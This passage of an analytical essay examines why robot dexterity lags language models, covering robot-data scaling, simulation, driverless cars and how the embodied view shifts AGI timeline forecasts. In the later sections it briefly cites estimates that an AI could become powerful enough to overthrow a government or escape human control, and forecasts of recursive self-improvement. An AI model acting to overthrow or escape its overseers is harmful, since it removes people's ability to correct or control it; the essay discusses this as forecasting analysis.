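- **Video of people.** There is plenty of it, but it doesn't record forces, and human hands differ from grippers. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) describes a system that learned from such video first. It still used 250 hours of robot data and then at least 50 demonstrations of each real task. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its models became able to use human video as they grew.
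- **Simulation.** A simulator can generate practice almost without limit, but only for things that it simulates accurately.
- **Robots already at work.** A fleet of 100,000 robots working ten hours a day would record 1.3 billion hours in less than four years. But few customers will buy robots that don't work yet, so the fleet would have to start with simpler jobs.

Physical Intelligence already uses a small version of the last method. An earlier model, π*0.6, improved by practising on real robots, and π0.7 then learned from recordings of that practice, including the failures. Since October 2026, outside developers in a test programme have also been able to train the company's newest models further on data from their own robots.

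For language models, developers can estimate how much better a model will get with a given amount of extra data. Researchers have found similar scaling laws for robots, but what they measure is mostly variety. Fanqi Lin and colleagues trained robots to do simple tasks and tested them in new places with new objects. Performance improved roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data, while more demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. If the failure rate after training in $n$ places is

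$$f(n) = k\,n^{-b},$$

and $b$ is 0.5 (an invented figure), cutting failures from 20 per cent to 2 per cent takes 100 times as many places. This would make the last few percentage points of reliability very expensive.

Variety also mattered in the experiments with π0.7. Removing the most varied fifth of the model's robot data made it much worse at new tasks, while removing a random fifth did far less harm. Total hours of data therefore probably overstate how much a company gains by recording the same warehouse job for another year.

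### Why walking came before handling

Legged robots largely avoided the shortage of data because they can learn to walk in a simulator. The program rewards a simulated robot for moving in the right direction without falling over, and runs thousands of copies at once. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot this way on a single graphics processor. It learned to walk on flat ground in less than four minutes and on rough ground in about 20. Engineers also vary the friction, weight and motor delays from copy to copy, so that the robot learns a way of walking that works across a range of conditions which, if wide enough, includes those of the real world.

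Walking suits this method because a robot touches the world in only a few places, and the ground hardly moves. If one step goes slightly wrong, the robot can usually correct it with the next. The goal is also much the same everywhere. Picking up a coffee mug, by contrast, depends on the shape of everything nearby, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup, Martin Hebert told ABC News.

Contact is the hardest of these to simulate. To hold an object of mass $m$ between two fingers, a robot has to press with a force of at least

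$$N = \frac{mg}{2\mu},$$

where $g$ is gravity and $\mu$ is grip, as in the example of the plate on the table. A full paper cup might weigh 300 grams. With $\mu = 0.5$, each finger has to press with about 3 newtons. If the cup is wet and $\mu$ falls to 0.1, the figure is 15 newtons, which could easily crush it. A cautious way of walking may work on both carpet and tile, but no single grip is safe for both cups. The robot has to find out how slippery the cup is, ideally by touch, and a simulator would have to reproduce what its fingers feel as the cup begins to slip. Cloth is worse, since it can fold in countless ways.

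Even people have trouble handling simulated objects. RoboDojo's expert operators succeeded in 76 per cent of its simulated tasks, and only 64 per cent of those requiring precision, compared with 100 per cent on real robots. The real tasks were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that simulated handling is a poor substitute for handling real objects.

Humanoid robots combine the two kinds of skill, and the difference is obvious. Nguyen and colleagues' operators could use an off-the-shelf program to control the G1 humanoid's whole body while recording demonstrations. The robot's tasks included carrying a box, hanging up keys and loading a washing machine. The five VLAs made 625 attempts in total, and none succeeded, although the robots completed some of the steps.

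Companies have therefore tended to give humanoids one repetitive job. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where they loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. This is real work, but repeating one task in a fixed place avoids most of the variety that makes VLAs fail elsewhere.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-known example of how long it can take to get from a demonstration to a service. Brooks recounts that in the 1980s a research vehicle used cameras to steer itself along a road. Google started its project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of Google's cars. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs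 of Phoenix in 2020.

By September 2026, Waymo served 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, Waymo announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could now hail a car (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Later that month, it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a day. The same data indicate that the cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

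Driverless cars work, but most people still don't use them. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates that put Waymo's fleets at a total of at least 3,600 cars, more than half of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Even the four million rides a month in Herger's headline would be only about 130,000 a day, in a country where people make roughly a billion trips a day.

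Much of the delay comes from the difference between doing something once and doing it almost every time. A demonstration needs one good ride, but a service giving 51,000 rides a day in California alone would have 51 failures there daily if one ride in 1,000 went wrong. Similarly, a household robot that did 30 chores a day with π0.5's 94 per cent success rate on the YAM robot would fail at about two of them, and that rate came from practising each task in the same place.

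But the timeline for driverless cars can't be applied directly to robots. In some ways driving is easier. A car only has to steer, speed up and brake, and it mostly has to avoid touching things, while a robot has to touch them correctly. People were also driving anyway, so companies could collect data by putting sensors on ordinary cars. But mistakes on the road can kill, while a robot that drops a towel can usually pick it up again. A factory might accept a robot that needs help every hour, as long as somebody is nearby. Robots could therefore become useful at much lower reliability than cars, especially outside the home. The history of driverless cars is mainly evidence against assuming that wide use will follow an impressive video within two or three years.

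### Common sense or motor skill

The results from robots can be read optimistically or pessimistically. The optimistic view is that language models supply the common sense that robots used to lack, so progress in language models soon leads to progress in robots. The pessimistic view is that they help a robot decide what to do but barely improve its ability to do it.

Physical Intelligence's work on Holson's challenges supports the pessimistic reading. The company also trained a standard vision-language model, which lacked π0.6's general robot training, on the same recordings of each task. This model never succeeded and completed only 9 per cent of the average task, compared with 72 per cent for the model based on π0.6. A few hours of demonstrations were enough only for a network that already had a wide range of physical skills. This is strong evidence that robot data is necessary, but the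 comparison doesn't measure how much the web training contributed, because both models had it.

In the reverse experiment, a version of RT-2 trained on robot data alone did very poorly. But a network with billions of parameters is likely to do badly when trained on a small dataset, whatever the subject, so this doesn't prove that the knowledge in web data was what helped.

The best evidence that progress in language models carries over to robots comes from Nguyen and colleagues' study. In 901 comparisons between a general model and a VLA on the same task, the general model got further in 394, the VLA got further in 265, and the rest were ties. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12.1 percentage points more of the task than the VLAs, GPT-6 Astra completed 11.0 points more, and Grok 4.7 completed 7.5 points less. The VLAs had trained specifically on the type of robot they were controlling,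 so these results are hard to explain if progress in language models does nothing for robots.

But getting further than a VLA wasn't very difficult in these tests, and every system failed at most tasks. Models also got credit for partial progress, such as approaching the right object and picking it up, and common sense probably helps more with those steps than with fitting a plug into a socket. The general models were not included in the tests with 100 demonstrations, so nobody knows whether they would have kept their lead over a VLA that had been given them.

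The evidence so far fits a division of labour in which web training helps a robot understand an unusual request, break it into steps and picture the result, while robot data provides most of its skill in movement. Common sense still matters a lot, since a robot that folds shirts perfectly is no use if it folds the wrong ones. But if movement skill comes mostly from robot data, a much better language model might not raise the success rate for plugging in a charger.

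A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would take vision-language models from several years, train each on the same robot data, and test them all on the same robot in unfamiliar rooms. Half of the tasks would mainly test knowledge, such as putting away whatever would spoil outside the refrigerator, and half would mainly test dexterity, such as plugging in a charger already in the gripper. If newer models did better only on the knowledge tasks, the pessimistic reading would be right about motor skill. If they also got steadily better at the dexterity tasks, progress in language models would be carrying over to the part of robotics that has been hardest to improve.

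## How the embodied view changes AI timelines

Forecasters who expect robots to stay clumsy for another decade will usually give a late date for AGI, as will those who think language models lack a proper world model. The two groups may still disagree about almost everything that happens before that date. Someone who holds the embodied view may forecast a later date because they define AGI to include physical skills, because they think it needs an ingredient nobody has found yet, or because they think economic change has to wait for robots. Different evidence bears on each of these reasons. The probabilities in the worked examples below are invented.

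### Definition, missing ingredient and bottleneck

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will match people at thinking by 2030, and a 20 per cent chance that it will match them at physical work by then. If AGI requires both, and the two are independent, the chance of AGI by 2030 is

$$0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1,$$

or 10 per cent. It can't be more than 20 per cent, which is the answer if AI never masters physical work without also mastering thought. The right figure is probably closer to 20 than to 10, because an AI that could do research would help to build robots, and because cheaper computing helps with both.

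The same forecaster might give thought a 75 per cent chance and physical work a 50 per cent chance by 2035, rising to 90 and 70 per cent by 2040. If only thought counts, her median date for AGI (the date by which she gives it an even chance) is 2030. If physical work counts too, her median is 2035 assuming physical skill never comes without thought, or about 2037 assuming the two are independent. Changing the definition of AGI therefore moves her median by five years or more, even though her forecasts for thought and physical work stay the same.

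A missing ingredient is a more serious reason for delay. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of AGI by 2030 is 60 per cent if current methods are enough, and 10 per cent if they lack something essential, such as the kind of world model that LeCun wants. The 10 per cent allows for somebody finding the ingredient in time. If $q$ is a person's credence that something is missing, her forecast should be

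$$P = 0.6\,(1-q) + 0.1\,q = 0.6 - 0.5\,q.$$

This comes to 50 per cent with a credence of 20 per cent, and 15 per cent with a credence of 90 per cent. These two people disagree only about $q$. Comparing trends would not bring them closer to agreement, because they already agree about how fast the laboratories are moving and how much computing they will have.

Someone who makes the bottleneck claim might expect AGI in 2030, robots that can do most manual jobs in 2040, and enough factories to build them in 2045. She gives the same date for AGI as an enthusiast who expects the economy to be transformed by 2033.

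It would be a mistake, though, to picture nothing happening in those 15 years. If a share $s$ of the economy's work happens at a computer, and AI does all of it at almost no cost while the people who used to do it move to in-person jobs, output can rise by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-s},$$

provided that in-person work gets no more productive. Using Dingel and Neiman's 46 per cent of US wages for $s$ gives a factor of 1.85. Spread over ten years, that adds more than 6 percentage points to annual growth. Retraining accountants as plumbers would take time, so the real gain would be slower. But a forecaster who measures transformative AI by rapid growth could see it arrive, and then see growth fall back, before robots could do much.

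### How one proof can push two forecasts apart

One might expect events like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to settle the argument about a missing ingredient, since everyone can see them. They often don't. Take a researcher whose odds are 4 to 1 in favour of a missing ingredient, which is a credence of 80 per cent. She decides that such a proof was four times likelier if nothing essential is missing. By Bayes' rule, she divides her odds by four:

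$$\frac{4}{1} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{1}.$$

Her credence falls to 50 per cent, which, with the figures above, raises her forecast for AGI by 2030 from 20 to 35 per cent. A colleague also starts at 4 to 1 but thinks the ingredient is about cameras and motors and has nothing to do with proofs. He considers the proof equally likely either way, so his credence stays at 80 per cent and his forecast at 20 per cent.

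An optimist might have started with odds of 1 to 4 before the proof. If she accepts the factor of four, her odds move to 1 to 16 and her forecast rises from 50 to 57 per cent. The gap between her forecast and the unmoved colleague's grows from 30 to 37 percentage points, although neither has made an arithmetic mistake. Even if he had accepted the same factor, his odds would still be 16 times hers, as they were before the proof.

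So the real disagreement is about the factor. One way to check it is to ask what a person would have concluded if the attempt had failed. Someone who would have taken years of failure in mathematics as a sign that language models lack something has to count success as evidence against that view. The colleague's position is consistent only if failure wouldn't have changed his mind either. LeCun's 2022 claim that text models would never know what happens to an object on a moving table doesn't do very well on this check, because it predicted that they would fail a question asked in words.

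The optimist can also go wrong by counting the same evidence repeatedly. If she divided her odds that something is missing by four for each of ten famous theorems, those odds would fall by a factor of more than a million. But the same skill produces all the proofs, so after the first few she should expect more whether or not anything is missing. Later proofs should change her odds much less.

### Forecasts with and without a robot

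Public forecasts for "AGI" differ in how much physical skill they require. Metaculus has two long-running questions, both still open in 2026, with about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. For "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a modest version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American school exam) and learn an old Atari game. For "general" AI, the system must pass a tougher, two-hour Turing test, have wide knowledge and program well. It must also control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions.

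The table gives the dates by which the forecasters, as of mid-2026, put the chance at 25, 50 and 75 per cent.

| Question | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |
| General AI, with the robot test | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The medians are a little over three years apart. The early dates differ by 18 months and the late ones by almost seven years, so the forecast for the harder question differs mostly in its longer tail of late dates. This is roughly what one would expect if forecasters think robotics will probably follow soon but might turn out to be very hard.

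However, some of the three-year gap comes from the stricter Turing test rather than the robot requirement. The weaker question also requires that the system have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, a condition that greater intelligence cannot help it meet. Developers train on most of the internet and rarely disclose exactly what the training data contained, so the 2027 date partly reflects doubt about whether anyone will build and document a suitable system. If the question covered only ability, the date would presumably be earlier and the gap wider.

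Two smaller questions on the site bear on the bottleneck claim. Thirty-five forecasters expect the world economy to be growing by 7.4 per cent a year five years after AGI, with a middle range of 3.4 to 11.6 per cent, compared with the usual rate of about 3 per cent. Twenty-eight forecasters expect 39.7 per cent of Americans to have jobs by then, compared with about 60 per cent now. If every job that can be done from home disappeared and nobody found other work, the figure would be about 38 per cent. The sample is small and nothing suggests that the forecasters reasoned this way, but their answer seems to fit an economy that has automated office work better than one that has automated everything.

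The best-known survey of AI researchers, run by AI Impacts in 2023, seems at first to show a far longer physical delay. The combined answers gave an even chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The even-chance date for all occupations to become fully automatable was 2116, down from 2164 in the 2022 survey. The dates for a 10 per cent chance were 2027 for all tasks and 2037 for all occupations.

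*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the 69-year gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey asked when occupations would become automatable, which doesn't require that machines actually be deployed in them. Physical skill can't explain the gap either, because "every possible task" already includes plumbing and surgery. The two answers look inconsistent, since machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every occupation. The most likely reason is that researchers think differently about "tasks" and "occupations". This change of wording moved the median about twenty times as far as the difference between the two Metaculus questions, so a single survey date deserves very little trust.

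The 2023 survey was still the most recent large one in early 2026, and its numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a newer panel of scientists, economists, industry leaders and experienced forecasters, who answer new questions every month. When they answered some questions again in April and May 2026, before the autumn's mathematical results, both the experts and the forecasters expected a larger impact from AI than they had nine months earlier.

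### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks is unusual in that he published dated predictions and has scored them every year. He made his main list on 1 January 2018 and plans to keep scoring it until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that he had done well overall but had been "a little too optimistic". He found this ironic because many readers had thought him gloomy.

In the summer, Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, went through what was left. These are his main dates for robots and animal-like intelligence:

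| Prediction | Date |
|---|---|
| Robot giving the elderly several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home, as an expensive product | Not before 2030 |
| The same, at an affordable price | Not before 2035 |
| AI with a continuing existence, at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 |
| Robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 |
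| Robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 |

He has marked the prediction about the elderly as correct 18 months early because he knows of no robot that can reliably do even one of the jobs involved, such as helping someone out of bed.

Most of these predictions are only that something won't happen before a certain year, so fast progress can prove them wrong but delay can't. Brooks seems to treat his own dates more like estimates, since he says that the products for 2030 and 2035 are "in real danger" because no laboratory has demonstrated a robot that copes with clutter, steps and narrow gaps. If those predictions are taken literally, a delay would make them safer. His record is therefore good evidence that robotics has not advanced faster than a cautious expert predicted, but much weaker evidence about when the robots will arrive.

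His scoring is also generous to himself in places. In 2018 he predicted that a new "next big thing" beyond deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts LLMs as a success, even though he explains in the same scorecard that they are deep neural networks. To his credit, he has changed the rules on driverless taxis in a way that makes his own prediction more likely to fail. He now counts services in which remote staff sometimes advise the cars, but still doesn't expect them in 50 of the biggest US cities before 2028.

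In 2025 he added predictions for the next ten years. One is that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Unlike most of the 2018 list, this prediction could soon prove badly wrong. If it holds and his hope for dexterous hands by 2040 is also met, those hands will have to arrive in the roughly four years after 2036.

### LeCun's and Erdil's dates

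LeCun's forecasts are harder to score. His claim that LLMs will not lead to real intelligence is about $q$ and gives no date. He also rejects the idea of AGI, which makes his views hard to compare with AGI forecasts.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, LeCun said that something better would replace the current kind of language model as the centre of AI systems within perhaps three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030. Nearly two years later, language models are still at the centre of the leading systems, but the forecast hasn't failed yet. Replacing them is also a lower bar than reaching human-level AI. In March 2026, LeCun and his co-authors wrote that fully autonomous learners with broad abilities are probably decades away.

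Erdil has changed his mind the most in public. While he worked at Epoch AI, he gave a median of 2055 to 2060 for US economic growth above 5 per cent a year, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. He based this largely on Moravec's paradox and AI's slow progress at acting on its own, at common sense and at routine physical tasks. His colleague Matthew Barnett put the same milestone at 2035 to 2040. In April 2025, Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* described Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had founded a company together to automate work, as having timelines of "2045+". Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed them, titled the first chapter of the interview "AGI will take another 3 decades".

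By November 2026 Erdil was at Google DeepMind, and Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that his median for full automation was 2040. This milestone differs from the earlier one, but full automation would presumably push growth well above 5 per cent, so his median on the earlier measure has moved by at least 15 years in less than two years. It is now close to Moravec's forecast of about 2038.

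Erdil's ideas about the order in which AI would automate tasks have held up better than the dates he predicted. This suggests that a forecaster who relies on Moravec's paradox can rank two tasks correctly and still be wrong by decades about when AI will automate each one.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a broader set of forecasts with 18 months of results and also found that most had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, though reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have produced good forecasts. Todd found that his own forecasts were too slow as well, even though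 he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

Todd's article is mostly about language models and the agents built on them, while Brooks was judging cars, robots and rockets. Together, they suggest that people have recently underestimated progress in software and overestimated it in machines that move. This evidence is limited, since Brooks's list is one man's and covers eight years. But if the pattern is real, a forecaster who corrects for it would move the date for thought earlier and the date for physical skill later, which would widen the gap between the two Metaculus questions.

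### Acceleration in software alone

The main argument against a late date is that AI could speed up its own development without waiting for robots, new chips or new data from the world. Erdil calls this the software-only singularity. Better AIs would use a fixed supply of computing power more efficiently to do AI research, which would produce still better AIs. This might deliver about ten years of progress in six months. In 2025 he and Besiroglu did not find an intelligence explosion plausible, but he now gives a software-only singularity a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening within three years.

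In the same conversation, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027 at slightly above 50 per cent. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

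A simple model shows what they disagree about. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes 12 months, each further doubling takes $f$ times as much work as the one before, and twice the ability means twice the speed. Then the doubling that follows $n$ earlier ones takes

$$12 \times \left(\frac{f}{2}\right)^{n}$$

months. If $f$ is 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then just under 7, and in principle an unlimited number of them would fit into four years. If $f$ is 2.5, they take 12 months, then 15, then almost 19, and the loop slows down.

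The supply of computing matters just as much. If researchers can't run more experiments, doubling their ability might speed up progress by a factor of only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The 2 in the formula then becomes 1.41, and with $f$ still at 1.5, each doubling takes 6 per cent longer than the last, so progress slows slightly instead of exploding. Better software can also reduce the computing each experiment needs, which would speed up progress. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to rule out either result, so both Erdil's estimate and Kokotajlo's seem defensible.

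The question for the embodied view is whether such a loop would produce only better mathematicians and programmers. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but accepts that current models are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editing. He argues that AI research is one of the narrow things models can excel at, because it offers many measurable signs of progress, and that better learning methods are useful everywhere. For example, engineers invented the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, to improve translation, and it was later used to generate images. Patel thinks AIs that are good at AI research could make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

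Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel replied that one could measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. These are sensible measures of learning, and the video game also requires acting, but none of them tests physical skill, such as handling a wet cup. A laboratory could improve on all of them for a year without finding out whether its robots had become less clumsy.

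Patel also sponsored a study of the first stage of training, which found that better data explained more of the progress between 2019 and 2026 than better network designs did. The data improved mostly through filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers do without expert knowledge of other fields. Patel takes this as a sign that AI could do this work too. The finding is less encouraging for robots, because filtering helps when there is too much data of mixed quality, and the touch recordings that Brooks wants mostly don't exist.

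AI researchers are split on the prospect of explosive growth. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. People at the companies see more of the unreleased systems but also have more reason to believe in them, so it isn't obvious whose opinion should count for more.

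### How soon robots would follow

Even if AI research speeds up sharply, when AI can do physical work depends on how long robots take to catch up. Kokotajlo expects AI's present weaknesses, including its need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly as progress accelerates. An AI that learned from every kind of experience as efficiently as a person could practise for an afternoon on one robot and copy the skill to all the others, without needing a billion hours of recordings. This would largely remove the shortage of robot data, the best reason for expecting a long delay.

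Factories may be less of an obstacle than they seem. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts current production at about 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots a year, the latter mostly vacuum cleaners. If recent trends continued to 2031, there would be about 75 million humanoids. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, understandably, since it starts from a very small base. Brooks ridicules a chief executive for expecting humanoids in 10 per cent of US households by 2030, which would be roughly 13 million robots, and says that no technology has ever spread at anything like that rate. The extrapolation requires several times as many worldwide a year later.

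Even if there were 75 million humanoids, they would amount to only about 2 per cent of the world's workers, although a robot that worked around the clock might replace three or four people. That would be an enormous industry, but humans would still do most physical work. It would also require software that doesn't exist yet, since robots still fail nearly all of the hardest unfamiliar tasks that testers give them. So if robots follow "quickly", that most plausibly means several years after the software is good enough. Brooks similarly distinguishes the speeds of new ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the whole economy, which people tend to treat as one speed.

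However, some kinds of transformative AI don't need a robot workforce. Christiano argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. The bottleneck claim therefore matters little to someone worried mainly about losing control of AI, but a lot to someone planning for the future of construction work.

Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. This forecast will soon test part of this view, and it is striking because he has the later median in the conversation. If he is right, either physical skill is arriving faster than Moravec's paradox suggested or folding laundry was never a good example of the paradox, and it would help to decide which before the result is in.

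### When the embodied view points to an early date

People usually take the embodied view as a reason to expect AGI late, but this depends on nobody finding the missing ingredient soon. Return to the formula with $q$, and suppose that the 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 if something is missing comes from a 12.5 per cent chance that somebody finds it in time and an 80 per cent chance that it is then enough. Now a laboratory finds it. For someone who was 90 per cent sure that something was missing, the chance of AGI by 2030 jumps from 15 per cent to

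$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.78.$$

For someone who was only 20 per cent sure, it rises from 50 to 64 per cent, so the person who had the later timeline now has the earlier one.

The result depends mainly on the 80 per cent assumption, which has some support. Companies have already built the data centres and collected the video, so a better method could use them at once, whereas earlier methods had to wait for computers to improve. The new systems could also start with all the knowledge in language models. And if LeCun is right that a good world model lets a machine learn physical skills in hours, robots would improve at about the same time. The definition of AGI would then cause less delay, and the bottleneck would be shorter too.

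Automated research makes this more likely. Someone who believes both that AI is missing an ingredient and that AI can rapidly improve its own software should expect thousands of automated researchers to be looking for that ingredient within a few years. Their forecast could reasonably have two peaks, one soon and one far off, with a median between them that is close to neither.

Existing world models are still too unreliable to suggest that the early peak has begun. LeCun said at Davos that a new kind of AI would arrive in three to five years, which would be compatible with AGI in the early 2030s. But he later estimated that autonomous learners would take decades, which suggests that he doesn't expect AGI to follow that quickly.
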